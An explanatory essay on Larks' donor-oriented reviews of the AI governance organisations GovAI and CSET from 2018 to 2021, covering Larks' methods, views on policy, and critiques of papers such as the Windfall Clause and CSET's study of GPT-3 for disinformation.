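# Larks' reviews of two AI governance organisations, GovAI and CSET, 2018–2021

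## What were Larks' reviews, and how did they judge an organisation?

From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly review of organisations working on AI safety, to help donors choose between them. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Most of Larks' readers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Larks had a background in institutional investment and wrote the reviews while holding a job. In 2018, Larks knew of nobody else attempting the comparison.

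Larks modelled the reviews on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and of securities analysts, who study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. The analysts are probably the closer fit, because GiveWell can estimate lives saved per dollar, while AI safety papers have no comparable measure. Larks admitted that the final weighing was subjective.

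The reviews covered technical research groups and some groups that study governance, meaning how governments, companies and researchers should handle AI. GovAI and CSET were two of the governance groups.

### GovAI and CSET

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a research group at Yale University and dates its founding to that group, in 2016, with Allan Dafoe as founding director. A successor programme started at Oxford in 2017 and became a research centre within the university's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2018. FHI studied existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Larks' last review gives GovAI's founding date as 2021, when the group left Oxford. The difference matters a little to a reviewer who judges by track record, since on the earlier date GovAI had already done five years of work by 2021. Until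 2020 Larks reviewed that work as part of FHI's.

GovAI's departure from Oxford began when Dafoe was offered a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI explained in 2021 that the university would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford centre depended on a dual appointment. The staff had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which they expected to have much lower administrative overhead and more room for new activities. Most of the group's community already worked outside Oxford. GovAI then relaunched with Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role. It said its mission was still to build a research community that helps humanity through the transition to advanced AI.

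Larks saw one possible drawback to the move, the loss of Oxford's prestige. A reader of GovAI's announcement raised a different concern, that an employee of an AI company would co-lead a group that might study the regulation of such companies. A GovAI staff member replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stand aside from the relevant decision, and that GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia.

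The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Washington think tank within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence community. Its funding came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work in these years. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the support on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) puts the first grant at $55 million over five years and lists CSET's aims, which were to assess technological developments around the world, write reports and briefings for policymakers, and prepare people for policy jobs. CSET focused first on AI because demand for policy analysis on the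 subject had "grown much faster than the supply", as Matheny put it in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

CSET grew fast, and after a further grant from Open Philanthropy it had more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports, and over $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025. Helen Toner, a member of its founding team, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. She joined GovAI's advisory board when it relaunched, and in September 2025 took over from Dewey Murdick as CSET's interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

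### From papers to a verdict

Larks started from what an organisation had published in the past year. The last review covered 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, because it had to come out in time for December giving. Larks gave each paper covered in detail a topic tag and a paragraph that summarised it and often added an objection or some praise. Larks chose papers that dealt mainly with AI or with general strategy on existential risk, and conceded that the choice came down to a feeling for what was relevant.

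Next, Larks compared the organisation's output for the year with its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Larks then compared its reserves with its planned spending, as a rough sign of how urgently it needed money. Larks also emailed the organisations a few simple questions and showed them drafts of their own sections; GovAI and CSET both received their drafts in 2021. At the end of each review, Larks named the groups Larks would donate to, but wrote the names in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first.

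A donor needs to know what the next thousand dollars will do. Average cost-effectiveness doesn't fully measure this, because a group can do excellent work with the money it has and still have little use for more. Larks partly addresses the problem by looking at reserves, but reserves don't show which projects new money would fund.

Larks relied mainly on public evidence because, in Larks' view, inside information favours whoever the evaluator knows socially, and readers cannot check it. This left out much of the field's discussion, which took place in unpublished documents that Larks could not see. Larks told readers who wanted inside information to look elsewhere.

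Larks preferred track records for the same reason. Larks thought many funders followed a "Great Man theory of investment", in which the main task is to find one very clever person and back them, and worried that this sends money to good talkers and to the funder's friends. In 2019 Larks saw "some merit" in backing individuals but believed in it "much less" than those funders did. By 2020 Larks saw "a lot of merit" in it and had begun asking organisations who had joined or left.

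Larks accepted that judging organisations by past output puts new ones at a disadvantage. In Larks' view, a young group should get its money from people who know it well, and a wider public can take over once there is a record to read, much as a start-up relies on insiders before it sells shares on the stock market. CSET's launch closely fits the first stage. Open Philanthropy had no CSET papers to read in January 2019, so it relied on private conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and on its opinion of Matheny, whose departure would have made it reconsider its support. Larks' method was of little use for judging such a grant until CSET's reports began to appear.

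Larks judged organisations by their papers and mostly left outreach aside, because its effects were harder to measure. Public interest in AI safety had risen a great deal, but nobody could say who had caused it. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work does this better than popular or political campaigning.

Counting papers is a sensible way to judge an AI laboratory, but it misses much of a governance group's work. Published reports serve the first of CSET's three stated aims and half of the second, while private briefings and the training of future officials leave little for an outsider to read. GovAI also ran fellowships and advised decision-makers. A low score on papers could therefore mean that an organisation was weak or that its best work happened in meetings, and Larks could not easily tell which from the available evidence.

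### Larks' views on policy, strategy and near-term issues

Larks already had firm opinions about AI governance work before reviewing the governance groups, and stated them in a methods section that changed only slightly from year to year.

Larks started from the view that civil servants make most technical policy in consultation with outside experts and interest groups, and argued that no useful AI policy would therefore pass until the leading machine-learning researchers agreed it was needed. Larks thought that pushing governments to regulate before then could do harm. Researchers might see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of progress, like the opponents of genetically modified food, and split into camps as people have over climate change. Researchers who resented safety laws as a burden would also be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the laws might not work anyway.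 Nuclear power was the only field Larks could think of where scientists live fairly happily with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists themselves. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably does more harm than good.

The wording of this passage hardly changed. In 2018 Larks cited researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu as examples of the experts who must agree; from 2019 the phrase was top researchers "in academia and industry". In 2020 Larks made the one encouraging case much less encouraging by adding that regulation had more or less ended progress in nuclear power, greatly harming the climate.

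The argument rests on analogies and on what Larks called an "impression", so it deserves moderate weight. It applies more to public campaigns than to think tanks. If officials make policy by consulting experts, as Larks described, an organisation that supplies them with well-informed experts is working through that process.

Open Philanthropy shared much of the worry. On its grant page for CSET, it warned that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might encourage it by drawing attention to the subject. It made the grant anyway because it expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, whatever CSET did, and it wanted officials to be well informed when they eventually acted. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Larks' order of work makes sense if governments will wait for researchers to agree,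 but otherwise somebody has to advise them in the meantime.

Larks' doubts about strategy research, the non-technical study of how AI may develop and what people should do about it, came from a simple picture of how the field succeeds. In this picture, researchers identify interesting problems, which draws new people in. They solve some of those problems, which brings prestige and draws in more people, and the cycle repeats. Larks pointed out that strategy papers have no place in this cycle. In 2018 Larks explained that such papers had been helpful in earlier years but that fewer of them now changed Larks' mind. From 2019 Larks complained more broadly that many strategy papers add little, and that people with a technical interest in the field would write some of them without a donor's help. Larks exempted technical strategy research, such as work on whether a machine should learn what people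 want by observing them or whether people should supervise strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones.

In 2021 Larks argued that a growing share of AI researchers would come to care about safety and voluntarily adopt safer methods, under pressure from staff, managers and some investors. Larks wrote that this route "does not operate via politicians, governments or voters", and that China was one of its weak spots. This set a high bar for an organisation whose purpose is to advise governments. Larks also acknowledged a bias in favour of less technical work, because a non-expert finds "wordy" papers easier to follow and judge than technical ones, even while thinking the technical ones much more valuable.

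Larks gave little weight to near-term AI issues, Larks' term for harms from existing or narrow AI, unless they had some bearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. In 2018 Larks argued that accidents with self-driving cars stay local and that manufacturers have strong incentives to prevent them. Automation, in Larks' view, destroys some jobs and creates others, and a machine that could replace people in nearly every job would practically be AGI, which would make survival the more urgent concern. Larks thought most talk of bias in AI systems came from people annoyed that the systems learn from data instead of from their critics' moral views. By 2019 Larks had a milder view of concerns about bias, calling them "essentially political" but seeing at least some connection to the problem of teaching human values to machines.

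A standard defence of near-term work is that it builds skills, allies and credibility for the larger problem. Larks' answer to this grew longer and sharper over the years. In 2018 Larks argued that people stop thinking of a task as AI once a narrow system has mastered it, so expertise in such tasks would bring little influence. By 2020 Larks was calling the tactic somewhat disingenuous and likely to repel people who could see that the near-term worries were mistaken. Larks also thought it could lead to bad law, and blamed privacy rules for making the pandemic harder to track. In 2021 Larks added that near-term work risked "attracting grifters" and that companies could use it as a kind of greenwashing, responding to concerns about extinction with a programme on privacy. Larks also conceded, as the earlier versions had not, that near-term work might create institutions for governing AI that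 could do useful work later. This is perhaps the best argument for much of what a policy think tank does, and Larks gave it one sentence before returning to the objections.

### Conflicts of interest

Larks had once held strict views on conflicts of interest and had criticised others for laxity. In 2019 Larks declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy and another funder because of conflicts. By 2021 Larks had many conflicts and could not disclose all of them individually because of "another ethical constraint". Readers should therefore assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review, including GovAI and CSET. Larks also asked readers not to treat the donation decision at the end of the review as a recommendation.

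Readers can still check Larks' remarks on a paper by reading it, but outsiders can't check how Larks decided how much space to give a group, how charitably to treat it, or which papers to pass over. An undisclosed interest would affect those decisions. Larks also noted that independent reviewers were scarce, since almost everyone able to judge the field had either taken Open Philanthropy's money or might want it one day.

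The 2021 review was the last in the series, although Larks had intended to write another. It ended with an advertisement for a research assistant to help with the next one. Larks explained that collecting scattered information now took time once spent on analysis.

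## What did Larks make of GovAI's research?

In 2021 Larks called the work that GovAI had done inside FHI "quite good" and expected it to stay that way, despite some loss of prestige. Larks was less positive about individual papers, and found fault with most of those that received more than a summary. The most common complaint was that arguments about today's AI, or about rivalry between countries, would not apply to AGI.

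Larks listed GovAI's earlier papers under FHI, so a reader has to work out which ones were GovAI's. For 2020, GovAI's annual report helps. The group had a core team of nine researchers that year and counted two major reports and 15 academic publications. At least eight of the 23 papers that Larks summarised under FHI that year were GovAI's. For 2018 and 2019, the best guide is the authors' names, especially Dafoe's.

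### Early papers, 2018 and 2019

Larks thought more highly of Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) than of almost anything GovAI published later. Dafoe wrote it to introduce future researchers to the field's open problems. Larks thought a new field needs easy ways for people to enter it, and called the agenda "potentially a very valuable document" for anyone highly concerned about governance. Larks also considered it a "major plus" that Dafoe covered policy for AGI as well as narrow systems.

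*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) did worse on the same point. Its many authors, including Dafoe and Garfinkel, warned policymakers about how people could use narrow AI to do harm. Larks thought the report introduced the threats well but hardly touched existential risk, so its main benefit was "credibility-building for later". It is odd that Larks allowed it this benefit, because in the same review Larks doubted that expertise in narrow AI would bring influence over the larger problem. Larks also gave the report less weight because its intended readers, politicians, seemed unlikely to help with AI safety.

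Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argues for putting safety provisions in international standards, such as those of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Larks objected that standards usually make existing best practice compulsory, and that nobody yet knows what the best practice is for AGI. This is a good argument against technical standards, but a weaker one against procedural standards, such as keeping records of tests or reporting accidents, which a company can follow before anyone has solved the technical problem.

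Two other papers from 2019 got a milder reception. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled what happens to attackers and defenders as both invest more. Larks mostly summarised the model, and noted that hacking in it resembles invading a thinly defended coast, because software has so many undiscovered flaws that an attacker could exploit. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI. Larks trusted the polling company, and thought the answers showed how little the public knew and how easily a question's framing swayed them. Respondents rated nearly every possible problem with AI as about equally important. The result fits Larks' view that campaigns aimed at the general public probably do harm, although people with weak opinions may also be the easiest to inform.

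### Publishing norms and strategic assets, 2020

In 2020 Larks was most positive about work relevant to how AI researchers behave. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe, asks whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. People who find a software flaw usually publish it after a delay, which often helps defenders because the maker can fix the flaw. The paper argues that this may not hold for AI research. Larks thought the point mattered because many people had used the comparison with software to criticise OpenAI for initially withholding its language model GPT-2.

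NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to require a statement of each paper's likely effects on society, and GovAI researchers and others published a practical guide to writing one. Larks praised the "good out-of-the-box thinking" of writing the page that everyone would find when they searched for help. GovAI counted more than 14,000 views of the guide, while the conference received about 12,000 abstracts. If progress comes from persuading AI researchers, as Larks believed, the guide may have been among the most useful things GovAI did that year.

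Larks gave Ding and Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* one of the longest paragraphs, and spent most of it disagreeing. Ding and Dafoe asked when a product deserves the attention of a country's leaders. Their answer multiplies three factors: how important the product is, how much its effects spill over onto people outside the sale, and how strong the rivalry is between countries. Larks doubted the second factor. Ding and Dafoe used railways as an example of private investors spending too little when benefits spill over, but Larks replied that railway investors were famous for bubbles. Larks also argued that nitrates in the First World War and nuclear weapons today matter because they have no substitutes, and could not see large spillovers in either.

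These are serious counterexamples if the factors multiply, since a product with almost no spillover would then score close to zero, however vital it was. Ding and Dafoe could answer that a country's risk of losing its supplies is a spillover, because the firm that buys abroad does not bear all the harm. Larks thought the paper should have explained why firms would not already allow for that risk.

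### The Windfall Clause

The longest argument between Larks and GovAI was about sharing the profits of AI. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, had suggested a "windfall clause" in his book *Superintelligence*, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a legal proposal. An AI company would sign a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The suggested threshold was 1% of the world's yearly output, then more than $800 billion, and the share owed would rise with profits. Signing costs a company little at first, because such profits are unlikely. For the same reason, O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American law permits the promise, even though directors must act in their company's interest.

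They had two main dangers in mind. AI might become better than people at nearly every job, leaving many unemployable through no fault of their own. The gains might also go to the shareholders of a few firms, because automation moves income from workers to owners, and because a company whose systems can apply what they learn in one business to another has an advantage over smaller rivals. In a 2019 talk, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe described the goal as working towards "distributing the gains from AI optimally".

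Larks thought it good to work on new ideas for governance but was "not very enthusiastic" about this one, mainly because it would do little to reduce existential risk. Larks suggested that encouraging AI firms to consolidate would do more. The objection holds for extinction, since O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mostly about jobs and inequality. But *FHI Report*, the forum post that announced the proposal, describes another kind of existential catastrophe. A powerful AI system might leave everyone alive but serve mainly the shareholders of the company that built it. If nobody could change this later, humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects. Larks' short verdict does not address that case, and consolidation could make it more likely by leaving fewer companies to share the gains.

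Larks had already raised economic objections in comments under the post. Suppose an investment returns 20% before tax. If corporate tax takes a quarter of the return and the Clause takes half, investors keep 5%, which is probably too little to attract them, so society loses the project. One of the proposal's authors accepted that the Clause would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic research behind Larks' point, but still thought the benefits were probably larger.

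Another problem is that investors may prefer companies that have not signed. Larks considered exempting all shares issued after signing as a possible remedy. If a company with 80 shares issued 10 more, the most it could owe would fall from 50% of profits to 50% × 80/90, or about 44%. But start-ups sell most of their shares after they are founded, so one that signed early could dilute its promise almost to nothing, which rules out this remedy but not the Clause itself. The author replied that a better option was probably to create a special class of shares on signing and hold it in trust.

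Larks (2023) returned to the subject in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* and reached a harsher conclusion. One hope for the Clause was that companies would race less if the winner had to share its profits. Larks replied that the winner's chief executive would probably decide where the money went. Without the Clause, an executive who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of the profits. If the Clause takes half, that share falls to 5%, but the executive also directs the 50% that goes to good causes. For someone with strong political views, controlling that money is roughly as good as owning it, and the risk that a rival will control it is a reason to go faster.

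This criticism is only partly fair to the original proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the money go to a separate body with its own contract, listed protection from improper influence as a requirement, and sketched three possible funds in an appendix. When a reader pointed to the appendix, Larks explained that the criticism was aimed at what companies would probably do in practice. Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust, and expected managers to have great influence over the make-up of any future one. The criticism is strong against a loose promise to give money to good causes, but much weaker against a trust whose trustees and beneficiaries the company cannot choose.

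Enforcement may be a deeper problem. In 2019 Larks reviewed an earlier paper by O'Keefe on how the law adjusts contracts when circumstances change. Larks doubted that this law would help hold a group to its commitments once the group had suddenly become much more powerful. A company that earned a windfall from AGI would be in that position.

### GovAI's first separate section, 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) draws lessons about AGI from the early years of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.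 Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that radical international control of a very dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be fragile and cynical. They also warned that secrecy can do harm and that technical experts need political skill.

Larks accepted that the subject was relevant to AGI and found the account very detailed, but wasn't sure how much anyone could learn from it, because the plan failed and perhaps neither side was negotiating in earnest. Zaidi and Dafoe largely agree about the bad faith and count it among their lessons. The failure is still worth studying because it shows where a later negotiation might break down. The Americans would not disarm until the checks were working, and the Soviets would not accept the checks while the Americans kept their bombs. Two countries competing to build AGI could get stuck in the same place. But one failure can't show what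 would have worked, and if neither side was negotiating in earnest, better terms might have changed nothing.

In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer and colleagues reviewed the tools that the US government could use to influence AI under existing law. These tools included research spending, limits on foreign investment, export controls, visa rules, secrecy orders, antitrust law and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. Fischer and colleagues described past uses of each tool and judged how plausible it was that the government would apply it to AI. Larks approved of the focus on existing law, because governments had relied heavily on existing programmes and powers during the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the pandemic. But Larks objected that the tools mostly concerned the race with China, while the problem of controlling AGI would remain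 even under a single world government.

The objection is fair about the paper's focus on national security, but the tools are more useful than it implies. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. That requirement had more to do with controlling advanced AI than with beating China, and it relied on a power that Fischer and colleagues had covered two years earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the more serious weakness of such tools may be that the next president can stop using them.

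Larks raised the question about AGI most plainly when reviewing Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021). The paper uses electricity as a model for military AI and argues that a country needs strong civilian AI industries before its armed forces can benefit much. If so, AI is less likely to spread quickly and upset American dominance. Larks was not sure that the conclusions "really pull through for AGI". The doubt is reasonable, because electricity needed trained engineers and rebuilt factories before it changed much, whereas AGI could by definition do much of that work itself.

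Dafoe wrote two papers on "cooperative AI" with researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. The papers dealt with groups of people and AI systems that have different goals. Larks thought much of the discussion was about human coordination, and wanted more on options open only to machines, such as two AI systems rewriting themselves to pursue a joint goal.

Zhang and colleagues' survey of machine-learning researchers disappointed Larks because the researchers seemed less concerned than the general public about value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. This counted against Larks' hope that researchers would come to care about safety on their own, although Larks wasn't sure how literally to take the answers. Larks also listed, without comment, a survey of AI researchers' immigration preferences that GovAI wrote with CSET.

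Larks praised *Future Proof* (2021) more clearly than any other policy paper that year, though GovAI researchers only helped to write it. The paper, by FHI's Toby Ord and colleagues, advised the British government to appoint a chief risk officer and to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Larks thought it had "a more realistic theory of change" than many earlier policy papers.

Larks' question about AGI makes sense for donors who want to reduce existential risk, and Larks asked it fairly consistently for four years. It is most useful when AGI would change the facts an argument depends on, as in the comparison with electricity. It is less useful for research on laws and institutions, because a government facing AGI would probably start with its existing ones.

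### How much is strategy research worth?

Many of these verdicts reflected Larks' belief that most strategy papers add little and play no part in the cycle in which solved problems attract recruits, who go on to solve more.

One reader, responding to the 2020 review, called that cycle "completely wrong" as a plan for success, arguing that fast growth fills a field with noise and makes deep work harder. But the reader agreed that strategy papers rarely improve anyone's understanding. Someone else objected that such papers give an overview of the field that is hard to get while exploring it. The first reader then conceded that strategy research was important but "ultra difficult", and that some early work by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another founder of the field, had been extremely useful.

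If a few strategy papers are very good and most are poor, donors should choose carefully between them but needn't avoid the whole category. Larks' verdicts fit this pattern. In 2019 Larks called two strategy papers by other researchers "excellent", one on economic growth and extinction and the other on a race to build AGI. Both used formal models and dealt directly with the largest risks. None of the GovAI papers discussed here received that verdict.

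Dafoe defended GovAI's range of topics differently in its report for 2020. He wrote that the technical and political nature of the problem was highly uncertain, so the field should build many kinds of expertise. On that view, some papers will turn out to be irrelevant, and nobody can know in advance which ones. This is a fair reply to a reviewer judging a single year's output, but it makes the programme hard to criticise, since almost any topic might prove useful one day.

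Citation counts are weak evidence, but they are more favourable to GovAI than Larks' verdicts are. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collected about 360 papers that organisations working on AI safety had produced since 2016, and separated technical work from "meta" work, which includes governance, forecasting and strategy. Larks quoted its finding that FHI had by far the most citations for meta work between 2016 and 2020. The figure covers all of FHI, so it doesn't show how much GovAI contributed.

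Riedel and Deibel warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and that papers close to near-term topics reach wider audiences and can dominate the counts. A report like *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* could therefore gain citations because it was close to near-term topics, which made Larks value it less. The database and Larks' reviews were also not fully independent, since Larks gave feedback on the database and Riedel commented on a draft of the 2020 review.

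Some of GovAI's ideas did spread. By GovAI's account, the Windfall Clause inspired the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, to start an initiative on sharing AI's benefits. Ding developed the argument about electricity into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Cooperative AI gained its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks* examines how groups of AI agents might fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. This is much closer to the discussion of machines that Larks had found missing from the original papers.

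## What did Larks make of CSET's research and its influence on government?

Larks summarised sixteen CSET papers in three years and gave an opinion on only a few of them. CSET did not exist when the 2018 review appeared. The 2019 entry described the organisation but summarised no papers, the 2020 entry summarised two, and the 2021 entry summarised fourteen. Larks used the same sentence in all three entries to say that CSET was, for the moment, "mainly focused on near-term AI issues".

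CSET's own count is much larger. In *CSET at Three*, a report on its first three years, CSET said it published its first papers in September 2019 and its 50th piece of analysis in September 2020, and counted 165 reports in total. Larks can't have missed much in 2019, when CSET had been publishing for only about three months, but missed most of its work in 2020. The two papers in Larks' 2020 entry, by Hwang and by Imbrie and colleagues, were both about American competition with China in AI, and Larks described them without evaluating them.

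Some of the omissions are reasonable. Nine of ten consecutive items from August and September 2020 in *Reports*, the list of publications on CSET's website, are translations of Chinese documents, mostly government budgets. Donors did not need reviews of documents such as the 2019 budget of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Larks also gave priority to papers that could affect a donation, and had assumed since 2019 that CSET had enough money. Still, Larks' remarks on CSET's research are based on fewer than a tenth of its reports.

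### Introductions to AI safety

Four of the fourteen papers from 2021 introduced AI safety to policymakers, and Helen Toner co-wrote all four. *AI Accidents*, by Arnold and Toner, covered robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar conditions), specification (whether the goal people give a system is the one they meant) and oversight. Larks summarised it as an attempt to link these ideas to near-term threats. Rudner and Toner wrote three guides called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. One was an overview, one covered adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a system), and one covered interpretability (the effort to explain why a model gives the answers it does). Larks called each one "a very basic introduction", but thought the overview at least had some "readthrough" to existential risk. Analysts use that word when news about one company tells investors something about another.

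This is hardly a criticism, because officials who are new to a subject need basic introductions. Larks had praised Dafoe's research agenda for helping researchers enter the field, but did not similarly credit CSET for helping officials. A donor who expects governments to act before researchers agree should value these papers more than Larks did.

The near-term label is also imprecise here, because robustness, specification and interpretability are problems for today's systems that people who worry about AGI study too. CSET was still following this research in February 2022, when it published a paper by Toner and Acharya. The paper used CSET's map of the scientific literature to find eight clusters of work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want.

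The label suits some of the other papers better, such as Baker's introduction to AI ethics and Crawford and Wulkan's paper on using prizes to encourage AI development. Imbrie and colleagues counted how often the media used four ways of framing AI's future, and Larks noted their finding that talk of "killer robots" had peaked in 2015.

Larks described Aiken's *Classifying AI Systems* in one sentence, as a set of simple schemes to help laymen sort AI systems by features such as autonomy. The paper came out of work for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. CSET belonged to a group designing a framework to help officials tell which systems carried more risk, and CSET ran an experiment to see which version people could use most easily. Larks' summary leaves out this background, which is probably the main reason to care about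 the paper.

### GPT-3 and disinformation

In CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, could write material for disinformation campaigns. They tried it on six tasks:

- GPT-3 excelled at writing short, varied messages on a theme such as climate change denial, with little human help.
- It did well at turning a headline into a longer story, and extra training made the results consistent.
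- It rewrote news articles with a new slant reasonably well, although this part of the study was small.
- It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers couldn't tell how potential followers would react.
- With a human operator, it produced credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups in minutes, and used stereotypes and racist language in doing so.
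- With a human choosing the best messages, it changed survey respondents' minds about withdrawing from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China.

The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five short messages. This is impressive, though opinions that shift after five messages may shift back just as easily. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would let the people running a disinformation operation write far more, but would not replace all of them. They recommended targeting fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to identify who or what had written a text.

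Larks described some of the experiments but did not mention this result. Larks' only comment was that the paper was "obviously written with a left-wing audience in mind", which made sense for people trying to influence the Biden administration. The use of climate denial and QAnon as examples partly supports this. But the persuasion test used foreign policy questions that aren't specific to the left. For example, President Trump agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan, and President Biden carried out the withdrawal. A donor also can't tell from the comment whether Larks thought the experiments were any good.

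### China and the immigration survey

Larks was warmer about CSET's translations, which made up two of the fourteen items. Both were Murphy's translations of Chinese documents, one on AI ethics and one on trustworthy AI. Larks thought translation "a pretty useful general activity" because China matters so much and so few people outside it read Chinese. But Larks found it hard to tell how much the ethics document mattered on its own, and regretted that the trustworthy AI document had little about existential risk.

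Larks was right that one document means little, but that is a reason to translate many. CSET had produced 357 translations from China and Russia and could publish 118 of them without breaching copyright. Its analysts used the translations in other work on subjects such as Chinese state budgets and the foreign technologies that China wanted. CSET's research also corrected exaggerations about China, such as an estimate repeated in Washington that the country spent $70 billion a year on AI research. CSET found in 2019 that the figure was probably about ten times too high, and the White House later cited the analysis. A donor who worries about a race to build AI might value that correction more than anything on Larks' list, but none of the reviews mentions it.

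In the CSET section, Larks did comment on the immigration survey, *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, all with papers at leading machine-learning conferences, 524 (17%) completed it. Of those living outside the United States, 58% thought they had a better than one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figure was 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada and 10% for China. Nearly 70% of the researchers in the United States said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 16% in China.

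Larks wrote that researchers want to live in the United States or Britain but run into legal problems, while countries like China and France mostly attract their own people back. This is accurate for China. About half of the respondents with a first degree from China would consider moving there, compared with roughly 5% of the others. But France also attracted researchers from elsewhere in Europe. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that some countries had few respondents, and that visas may seem less of a problem where employers want fewer foreign researchers.

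Larks did not say what the survey meant for existential risk. The implications are unclear, because easier visas would strengthen American AI research, which would please donors who want the United States to stay ahead but not those who want AI research to slow down. The survey is only partly CSET's work. Zwetsloot worked at CSET, which also provided institutional support, but GovAI published the paper with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

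### Checking an arms control treaty

In CSET's *AI Verification* (2021), Mittelsteadt examined how countries could check that others were keeping to a treaty on military AI. Larks picked out one suggestion, Van Eck phreaking, which means working out what a computer is doing from the electromagnetic signals it gives off. Larks thought this "very cool" but not very practical.

Mittelsteadt's paper was probably the CSET paper most relevant to Larks' usual question about AGI. An agreement to limit AGI would, like the Baruch Plan, need checks that rivals trust. Mittelsteadt was mainly concerned with military systems such as autonomous weapons, and a way of inspecting a drone may be useless for inspecting a data centre. Larks did not raise the AGI question here, though the answer could have been useful.

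### Connections and staff

In 2021 Larks wrote that CSET seemed to have good connections to the US government, "especially the Democratic Party", which was then in power. Larks's only evidence was that Jason Matheny had left CSET to take several senior roles in the Biden administration. Larks also wrote that most of CSET's hires "seem to be politics people, not EA people". Larks gave no count of meetings, appointments or hires to support these impressions.

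A single departure is weak evidence of party ties. CSET gave its 200th briefing to policymakers in May 2020, so any executive branch officials it had briefed by then served under Trump. CSET reported that both administrations had taken up its research on immigration. Mark Lewis, a senior Pentagon research official under Trump, recalled that people in meetings there often cited CSET's work to argue that China was "not 10 feet tall". All this comes from CSET's own publicity, but it suggests that CSET's access did not depend on the Democrats.

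According to CSET's figures, it had employed 95 staff and 78 students by the end of its third year, and 19 of them had moved into public service. Larks reported Matheny's departure without calling it a success or a loss. It was arguably both, because preparing people for public service was one of CSET's two main goals.

### Nuño Sempere's evaluation

Larks linked to another evaluation of CSET, in Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), which covered groups concerned with the far future. Sempere looked at CSET's testimony to Congress and other official bodies, research, media appearances, translations and forecasting, a much wider range of think tank work than Larks reviewed.

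Sempere was interested in the testimony because Open Philanthropy worried about premature regulation. Sempere found the testimony thoughtful and mostly careful, and thought it unlikely to have done harm, but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. It was also awkward to decide which testimony to credit to CSET, because one witness on the list had testified for OpenAI and another for GovAI.

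Sempere gave a better reason than Larks did for worrying about partisanship. Some of CSET's positions, such as welcoming skilled Chinese immigrants, divide the American parties. If CSET never supported a distinctly Republican position, people might come to see it as partisan whatever its intentions. Sempere also said that hiring outside EA meant CSET could grow much faster than organisations that recruit from that small movement, but that its staff might not share EA's concern for the long-term future.

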